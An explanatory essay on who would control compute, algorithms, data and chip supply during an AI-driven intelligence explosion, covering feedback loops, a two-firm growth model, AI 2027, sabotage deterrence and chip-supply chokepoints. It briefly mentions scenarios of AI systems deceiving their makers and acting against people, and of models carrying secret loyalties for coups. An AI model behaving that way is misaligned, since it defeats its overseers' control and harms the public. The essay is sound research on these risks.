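# Who controls the inputs to rapid AI capability growth: compute, algorithms, data and chip supply

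## The inputs to AI progress and the three feedback loops

Companies build advanced AI systems from computing power, algorithms and data, and the computing power depends on a steady supply of specialised chips. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving these inputs, but AI systems now do a growing share. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

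If AI takes over the rest, progress could speed up so much that years of advances arrive within months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Control of the inputs would then matter far more than it does today, because a small lead could become very large before anyone else caught up. Who would have that control depends on which inputs AI can improve by itself, and how fast.

### What goes into a better model

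Developers use computing power, or compute, in three ways: to train models, to run them (inference) and to test research ideas (experiments). These uses compete, since a chip answering customers' questions is not available for an experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models them separately because a shortage of each would slow progress at a different point. Too little compute for experiments slows the search for better methods, while too little for training limits the models themselves.

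Algorithms are the methods by which a developer turns compute into capability. Researchers can measure progress in algorithms by how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms allowed developers to train a model that predicts text equally well with 1/700 of the computation.

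Data means the text, code and images that models learn from and, increasingly, the exercises that developers generate for them. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around the shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This approach is slower and more expensive in biology, where checking an answer may require laboratory work.

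Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data, and that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that help mainly at large scale. If so, a good algorithm is much more useful to a developer with many chips, and a rival with fewer chips would not catch up just by learning it.

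Chip supply is the chip industry's capacity to add to compute, the stock of AI chips already running. Nvidia and others design the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits.

Effective compute combines the inputs into a single measure, physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a developer starts the year with the compute of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. By December it has 400,000, and its researchers have found training methods that need a third as much computation for the same result. Physical compute has grown fourfold and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. The developer can now train a model that would have taken 1.2 million H100-equivalents with January's methods.

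*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses multiples close to these for the years before its publication. It puts annual growth at a factor of 4.2 for compute and 3 for algorithms, which together increased effective compute roughly tenfold each year. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute had produced one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

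The software part of this is much less certain than the example suggests. The GPT-2 figure is equivalent to a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, which is more than sixfold a year. The two need not contradict each other, because the GPT-2 figure is for one modest target over seven years and the faster estimate describes recent progress. But projected forward three years, the first gives a gain of about 17-fold and the second about 250-fold.

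### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

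Cunningham and colleagues point out that "unquestionably" is too strong, because ideas may get harder to find or some scarce input may hold up the process. Suppose each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If the next doubling of speed takes three times as much work as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. In general, progress accelerates only if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output.

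Observers disagree about whether anything like Good's process has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some see its early stages in how researchers now use AI, while others see a more mundane use of tools in work that people still direct.

Good's argument also leaves out hardware. A better design for a mind is of little use without chips to run it on, and those chips have to be manufactured. Davidson and colleagues therefore split the process into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves: software, chip technology or chip production. They admit that the number three is somewhat arbitrary, but the division is useful for studying control because different people do the work in each loop and the loops run at different speeds.

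### Three loops

Software covers algorithms, data and everything else that raises capability without new chips. Today, the technical staff of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do the work of improving it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that there are probably fewer than 10,000 such researchers in the world. In the software loop, AI would do all of their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better models add to the research workforce. More capable models can do research tasks that earlier models could not, and more efficient models do the same tasks with less compute, so the same chips supply more research labour.

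The software loop is the quickest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. It is also likely to be the first loop that AI automates, because the work is entirely digital and developers can record every step to train their own models. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that software alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the research. Whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips is still disputed.

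Chip technology determines the quality of chips, meaning how much computation each one does. Researchers at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies now develop this technology. AI would take over all of the thinking in this work, but not the manufacturing. Davidson and colleagues expect this to happen later than in software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not develop AI, and new processes must be tested in physical experiments.

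The lags are also longer. A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to matter takes many months. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the existing stock would take about a year. They say it could take less time if developers devoted a larger share of the new chips to their biggest training runs.

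They give this loop odds of about 65%, based on historical evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that from 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold. That is about four doublings of input and twenty of output, or nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of input. A productivity measure that 80,000 Hours takes from the same research puts the ratio at two and a half. Even the lower figure is well above the threshold. But the investment paid for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' time, and AI would supply only the researchers' time, which is a good reason to put the odds well below what the history alone implies.

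The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots would have to replace all the miners, hauliers, construction crews and factory operators who now contribute to production, and each new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues nonetheless give this loop the best odds of the three, about 80%. If robots can build robots and factories, doubling their number doubles output, and any improvement they make to their own technology raises it further. Scarce minerals could limit this growth, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The 80% is a judgement about what happens once robots can do all the work in the production chain, which is the hardest step.

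Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a companion note to the research institute's essay on the three types, estimates rough upper limits on how far each loop could run.

- For software the yardstick is the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. If the first AI to match top human experts needs 10^29 for its training, software has five orders of magnitude to gain before it learns as efficiently as a person. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution did not design the brain for research, so the note adds another four to ten. The midpoint of the total is about 12.
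- For chip technology the ceiling comes from physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip at the limit would do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against about 10^13 when Forethought wrote. That leaves room for about 6 orders of magnitude, of which only about 2 are within reach of present methods.
- For chip production the constraint is energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold, and energy supply about 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth, gives about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add 9 more.

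Forethought fairly calls this a rough research note. Its software estimate runs from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, a millionfold range. The figures are upper limits, not forecasts, because regulation, war or diminishing returns could stop any of the loops long before physical limits do. They do support the weaker claim that none of the three inputs is close to exhausted.

The lags deserve at least as much attention as the odds. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers have neglected the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around a loop. Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, in which AI researchers run on chips and work twice as fast each time chip speed doubles. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and an infinite number occur within four years. This cannot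 happen if a new generation of chips always takes at least, say, three months to make. Growth could still outrun any exponential curve, but each trip around the loop would give rivals, suppliers and governments some time to respond. They would have far more time if the loop ran through factories than if it ran through software.

### How the loops combine

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start one after another, fastest first, and to add to one another. Better chips allow new software designed for them, so a stalled software loop may restart once the chip loops begin. The result is three kinds of intelligence explosion.

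| Kind of intelligence explosion | Loops at work | Slowest step | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model (about three months) | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making a large stock of new chips (many months) | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
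| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new chip factories (years) | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

These odds are the essay's own very rough judgements. They apply only after AI has taken over all the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They are also odds of acceleration, which is not quite the same as an explosion. Replacing people with AI could produce a single, lasting jump in the pace of progress without any further acceleration, and Davidson and colleagues would still call that an intelligence explosion if the jump were large enough.

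*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives some later support to the idea that the loops reinforce one another. In its formal model, progress in one research field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research together with only 5% automation elsewhere sent growth to infinity within six years. The infinity is not a literal forecast. Ord's objection also applies, since equations of this type treat improvement as continuous and leave out the time it takes to train a model or fill a data centre with new chips. The more useful result is that the simulation needed so little automation outside software.

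The 2025 essay describes three possible scenarios. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are together too weak to make progress accelerate. A full-stack intelligence explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the chip loops pick up later, from a fairly slow start. In the rapid scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the lags in chipmaking, so the hardware loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

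Opinion on which is most likely splits partly by profession. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One, which includes many computer scientists and philosophers, expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months and driven mainly by software. The other, largely economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. The timescale matters a great deal for who has control, because the stock of chips and who holds it will hardly change in a few months, while nearly every chip in use twenty years from now has yet to be made.

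### What it means to control an input

Control over an input can mean being able to use it, to keep others from using it, or to cut off a party that depends on it. An organisation often has one of these abilities without the others. A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre can use them, but the owner decides who else may and can end the contract. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but nobody can keep others from using it. A firm that makes chip-printing machines may train no AI models and could still stop a chip factory from expanding.

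Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make a similar distinction. They say the owners of chips and algorithms would directly control an AI-technology intelligence explosion, while the owners of the semiconductor supply chain would have indirect power over it. The strength of that indirect power depends on how long it takes to have an effect, because a supplier that refuses to ship new chips does not switch off the ones already running in a rival's data centre. If software improvements alone can complete the process in a few months, the refusal comes too late to matter much, but if the process needs new chips every year and new factories after that, the refusal could stop it.

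People hold four views of who would end up in control, because they disagree about which feedback loop will matter most and which inputs anyone can withhold. Some think the holders of today's chips and best algorithms would take the lead, because software improves fastest and needs no new factories. Others think the companies and countries along the chip supply chain would share power, because software gains would soon depend on better chips that none of them can make alone. A third group expects the countries that can build factories, power plants and robots fastest to win in the end, because an explosion that lasts for years would depend on industrial capacity. A fourth doubts that anyone could keep control for long, because algorithms and data spread too fast.

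## The view that holders of today's chips and algorithms take the lead

On this view, whichever organisation has the most chips and the best algorithms when AI takes over AI research would control what follows. Davidson and colleagues reason that such an organisation could run a faster software intelligence explosion and reach more advanced capabilities first. They expect this to happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and frontier developers. If the explosion is large enough to put the front-runner very far ahead, they say, power could end up with one country or even one company.

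The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the argument to a wide audience in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and an intelligence explosion to follow between 2027 and 2029. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would come in the 2030s and give its holder a decisive advantage. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) counts the first forecast as still open, because AI had not yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish on its own, and lists the later ones as pending.

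### Why a small lead would widen

The argument depends on chips being slow to make. If an explosion lasted less than a year, each company would have to get through it with roughly the chips it already had, and a company that fell behind could not buy more in time to catch up.

Meanwhile, the leader's automated researchers would be improving its software. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast such a workforce could grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of automated researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. In a software explosion, with compute held fixed, growth would come only from the part of the tenfold gain that doesn't depend on larger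 training runs, but even a fraction of that would far exceed the growth in human research effort.

More researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for chips to run their experiments. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, says that in the group's model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold before a lack of experimental compute prevented further gains. Lifland expects a very fast explosion to come mostly from better "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The group defines a researcher with five times better taste as one who gets five times as much out of the same experimental compute. Such improvements benefit the company with the most chips most, provided that they do not leak to its rivals.

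### An illustration with two firms

A simple equation makes it possible to see when a lead widens and by how much. Let C be a firm's chips and A its software efficiency. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to C × A. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

g = k · (C·A)^λ · A^(−β) = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how progress scales with research effort. Doubling the effort doubles monthly progress when λ is 1, but lower values mean that some researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Returns to research equal λ divided by β, and progress accelerates when this ratio exceeds 1.

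Suppose two firms start with equally efficient software, but the leader has twice as many chips, and neither firm gets any more. If λ is 1 and the leader's first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the follower's takes six.

| Returns to research | Time for the leader to improve about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) | Follower's improvement by then | Length of the leader's tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
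| 1.2 | 19 months | About 12-fold | 1 month |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 32-fold | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 74 months | About 120-fold | 14 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Davidson and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2 for returns, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers every row.

In all three cases, the follower takes the same path as the leader at half the speed. With returns of 1.2, the follower after 19 months is where the leader was after nine and a half. With returns of 0.8, it ends up 37 months behind, a much longer lag, but is much closer in capability. A gap of a few months is hard to interpret without knowing how much progress the leader makes in a month.

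A head start in algorithms produces a growing lead only if returns exceed one. Consider a case where the two firms have equal chips, but the leader starts three months ahead, with software twice as good. With returns of 1.2, the leader's software is about six times as good as the other firm's by the time it has improved 1,000-fold. With returns of 0.8, the lead shrinks to about 15% by that point. Having twice the chips produces a growing lead in either case, although with returns of 0.8 the lead can never exceed a factor of 16.

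The result also depends on λ. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5 and returns stay at 1.2, the leader takes 23 months to improve 1,000-fold, and the follower has improved 86-fold by then instead of 12-fold.

By the estimate given earlier, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Even in the top row of the table, the leader's 83-fold advantage over the follower is about two-thirds of such a jump on a logarithmic scale. The leader would have a clearly better model, but probably not one that could overpower a rival state.

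The gap becomes enormous only if the process continues. Under the equation, the leader improves over 200,000-fold in 24 months and the follower about 31-fold. By then the leader's software would have to double in efficiency every twelve days, while training a new leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other quick improvements probably could not produce that much progress alone. The case for a single winner therefore requires shorter training times and several orders of magnitude of remaining software improvement, as well as returns above one.

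### *AI 2027* as a race for inputs

The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project. Its central race is about chips, algorithms and stolen model weights (a model's trained parameters), though much of the plot concerns AI systems that deceive their makers.

A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race, with its competitors three to nine months behind. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it old and hard to work with. The Chinese government responds by bringing the country's best researchers together in a collective led by one company, DeepCent, and sending over 80% of new chips to a single site at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, the government's agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic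 research.

The theft is not enough for China to catch up. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent 10%, the same two-to-one ratio as in the illustration above. DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic research 25 times faster than it would be with people working alone, and DeepCent's makes it 10 times faster. DeepCent is only two months behind, but in that time OpenBrain makes as much progress as human researchers would in about four years.

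Both governments then consider using force to change who holds the chips. The White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising that company's share of world compute to 50%. It also asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

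A shortage of compute also limits the leader. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its newest model, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times faster. The copies speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain has too few chips to run all the experiments they could design.

The race has so far been closer than in the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the top American companies were within about two months of each other, and that measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI was ahead when the group began writing in early 2024, mostly because it was the first to use much more compute than the others. He said the group should have been able to foresee a close race if it had guessed that compute would not stay concentrated.

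This history supports the view's premise, because chips largely decided who was ahead, but it weakens the conclusion, because no company had a large enough share of them to stay ahead. In the equation, two firms with equal chips and equal software stay level whatever the returns. Lifland thinks a close race makes concentrated power somewhat less likely, because several companies can check one another, unless the government picks one and helps it crush the rest.

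### How a lead in capability becomes power

A company or country with much better AI than its rivals does not automatically have power over them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A company could become the richest in history and still fall well short of that.

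The military route is the most direct. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly develop "superweapons", such as advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones and cyberweapons that destroy whatever they target. They put more weight on the ability to develop and field each new generation before others can respond than on any one weapon. Such a state might undermine nuclear deterrence, which has so far protected weaker nuclear powers from stronger ones.

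Economic power would probably come earlier, since it needs only customers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a cheap model in July 2027 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and investors put billions into start-ups that build on AI. Trailing companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. That much income would also let a leader order more chips than anyone else, so a software lead could become a hardware lead once new chips were available.

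Dependence is another source of power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI. They would use it to patch software as fast as attackers find flaws, detect fraud and, eventually, defend countries against AI-run militaries. A company whose model was far ahead would then be selling governments something they could not safely go without, and they would find it hard to punish the company or even check what the model was doing.

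### The few people with access

A lead could also change who holds power within a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in a 2025 Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, and fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would make their help unnecessary.

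The coups report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would persist when an army or ministry later used it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had much weaker ones. Senior staff at a frontier developer are especially well placed to do the last two, because they work with new models before outsiders do and control how the company trains them. The report recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share their strongest capabilities among several parties.

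*AI 2027* illustrates how few people might be involved. Apart from Chinese spies, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen government officials. Later in the scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after intense protests by employees. By then, most of those employees can no longer contribute usefully to the research. It is hard to see why their protests would sway the White House, and a company that could run without its staff would have less reason to listen to them.

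There is no good way to put a probability on such outcomes, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. The numbers are mostly gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges, so the point that a lone company would have to get past its government is more useful than the percentages.

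### Rivals with more chips

Under the same equation that produces a widening lead, a leader could also lose its lead to a rival with more chips. Suppose the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's, but the rival has twice the chips. With returns of 1.2, and with the leader's first doubling again taking three months, the rival catches up in about three and a half months. Even if its software starts out only a tenth as efficient, it catches up in about 13 months. In this example, the growth rate is proportional to the number of chips but only to the sixth root of software efficiency, so a firm with the best algorithms and a middling stock of chips is in a weak position.

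In *AI 2027*, the American companies other than OpenBrain together hold half of the world's compute, two and a half times OpenBrain's share. On this view, they would have the advantage over OpenBrain if they pooled their chips and methods.

People who expect a single winner can reply that these companies are competitors with secrets to protect and customers to serve, and that they would have to agree to merge their efforts within months. They might not know they needed to, because outsiders in the scenario often see models at least a few months behind those OpenBrain uses internally. The leader can move chips from serving customers to research without asking anyone. But Lifland expects the gap between internal and public models to be smaller in a close race, which would give rivals more warning.

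### The delay before physical effects

Software can improve much faster than anyone can build weapons, power plants or factories. Even in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives in December 2027, robots spend the next two years building up industry before the AI systems act openly against people. Forethought likewise expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than research that depends on slow or expensive experiments. While physical industry caught up with software, rival states would still have their armies and nuclear weapons.

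The delay could also begin earlier and last longer. Lifland's median estimate is that superintelligence arrives two years after AI fully automates coding, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Over ten years, other countries could build many new data centres and chip factories, and today's stock of chips would hardly matter.

There are two good replies for the shorter timescale. First, cyberattacks and propaganda need no factories. Officials in *AI 2027* fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent's computer systems defenceless. Second, a leader can wait for its factories if its lead is still growing. The delay protects rivals only if they use it to catch up or intervene.

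### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any major power would intervene to stop another from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper, a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and threaten everyone. Its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project in both cases, and the threat of sabotage alone might deter the state from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

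MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, because it relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds rather than of revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it can therefore deter even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged its project. They consider current projects easy targets because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Guarding against all this would take time and money that a project's owner would rather spend on research.

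Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis objects that this could happen within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that monitoring could support earlier red lines if necessary.

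Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that stops its programme under threat loses about as much as one that is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they say, the threat would slow it by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and might push it towards less dangerous methods.

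The two-firm illustration also suggests that a rival may find it hard to judge when to act. With returns of 1.2, the leader takes 19 months to improve its software 1,000-fold, but halfway through that period the software is only about 12 times better, and most of the gain comes in the final months. A rival that waits for unmistakable evidence may therefore act too late, but if it acts early it may attack what turns out to be an ordinary research programme.

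Sabotage might also fail. In *AI 2027*, the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, but China has already cut DeepCent's main site off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. The remaining options are more violent. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a country about to come second has a strong incentive to do something drastic, such as striking the leader's data centres. He suggests that, at best, the danger would push the two sides into a deal. Only states can use this kind of deterrence, so it doesn't help citizens or smaller companies who fear a leader in their own country.

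Some who take the single-winner scenario most seriously would rather prevent it by other means. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project now proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Forethought recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It adds that some power-sharing agreements are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. This is particularly true of agreements to share chips, because chips that reached other countries after a rapid software explosion had begun would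 probably arrive too late to change who was ahead.

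## The view that power is shared along the chip supply chain

The case for a single winner depends on software being able to improve by several orders of magnitude on existing chips. If it cannot, the leader will soon need more and better chips, which no company or country can make alone. Davidson and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion driven by both software and chip technology would involve the United States but also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chip suppliers in those countries, and the governments with authority over them, would then influence how fast the process ran and who took part.

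### When software gains run short

In the two-firm illustration, this could happen after roughly two and a half years. With returns to research of 0.8 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency takes about a fifth longer than the last. The leader's first doubling takes three months and its seventh takes eight and a half. If the world's stock of chips triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so by the seventh software doubling, a leader that kept its share of the world's chips would gain more from new chips than from better software.

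With returns of 1.2, software keeps accelerating and that point never comes. Estimates of returns fall on both sides of one, so they don't settle whether software would keep accelerating. But developers are still likely to need chips, because automated researchers have to test their ideas. Even OpenBrain in *AI 2027* runs short of chips for experiments.

Davidson and colleagues also expect developers to use up the quickest improvements first, starting with software, then turning to new chip designs that existing factories can print, and only later to improvements in the factories themselves. A better machine from ASML, for instance, raises output only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. Each of these shifts would make a developer more dependent on companies it does not own.

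### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs the B300, an AI chip widely used in 2026, in California. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised design software, most of which comes from two other American companies, Cadence and Synopsys.

TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers. It coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan, and uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML makes EUV printing machines. According to the think tank MacroPolo, each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and its lasers from another, Trumpf. Other machines add and etch away layers between printing steps. Their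 leading makers are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS. The base beneath that layer contains an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

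Most of the market shares in the table below come from closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). The figure for TSMC's wafers comes from Epoch AI, and those for memory come from AGI Track's *Compute Substrate*. AGI Track also estimates how long a new factory takes. The replacement times for optics and film come from The Machine Behind AI, another anonymous website, and those for design, design software and other tools are rough judgements.

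| Step | Main suppliers and their share | Country | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 85% of AI chips | United States | Two to three years for a new design, less if Google, Amazon or AMD chips will do |
| Design software | Cadence and Synopsys, most of the market | United States | Several years |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100%; Zeiss, 100% of the optics | Netherlands, Germany | Over 10 years for the optics |
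| Other tools | Japanese firms, 96% of photoresist-processing machines; American firms strong in etching and deposition | Japan, United States | Several years |
| Materials | Japanese firms, over 90% of photoresist; Ajinomoto, nearly all of the insulating film | Japan | Over 5 years for the film |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of advanced wafers | Taiwan | 4 to 5 years per factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 28%, Micron 22% | South Korea, United States | 6 to 24 months |
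| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE, about 75% | Taiwan | 2 to 3 years |

The shares are more reliable than the times, although estimates of South Korea's share of HBM range from 78% to 88%. The easiest time to check is the four to five years given for factories. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC announced its move to Arizona in 2020 and that its first factory there was still increasing production in July 2026. The second will begin volume production of more advanced, 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The estimate therefore looks optimistic for a country starting afresh, even with the world's best chipmaker building the factories.

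Packaging capacity can grow faster. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC increased its CoWoS output almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But TSMC already knew how to make this kind of packaging, so a newcomer would probably take longer.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a position in a supply chain can give a country power over others. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) describes the condition they identified as one in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage.

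Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Large hubs are hard to displace because they have lower costs and attract more users, and their operators learn more from each transaction. Businesses build these hubs to be efficient, and governments can then use them to coerce others. Earlier scholars had expected globalisation to spread power out, because countries that depend on each other have reasons to avoid conflict.

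A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to give the hub orders. For example, the United States could obtain information from internet companies but had no institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off. With SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that carries banks' payment messages, the United States and its European allies could do both, as long as they agreed. When several countries control the hubs, they may have to act together.

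The chip supply chain fits this theory well. TSMC became a hub partly by learning from the many customers whose chips it makes. It also knows who has ordered advanced wafers about four months before the chips ship, so Taiwan could be among the first to learn that a company or country was preparing for a large expansion.

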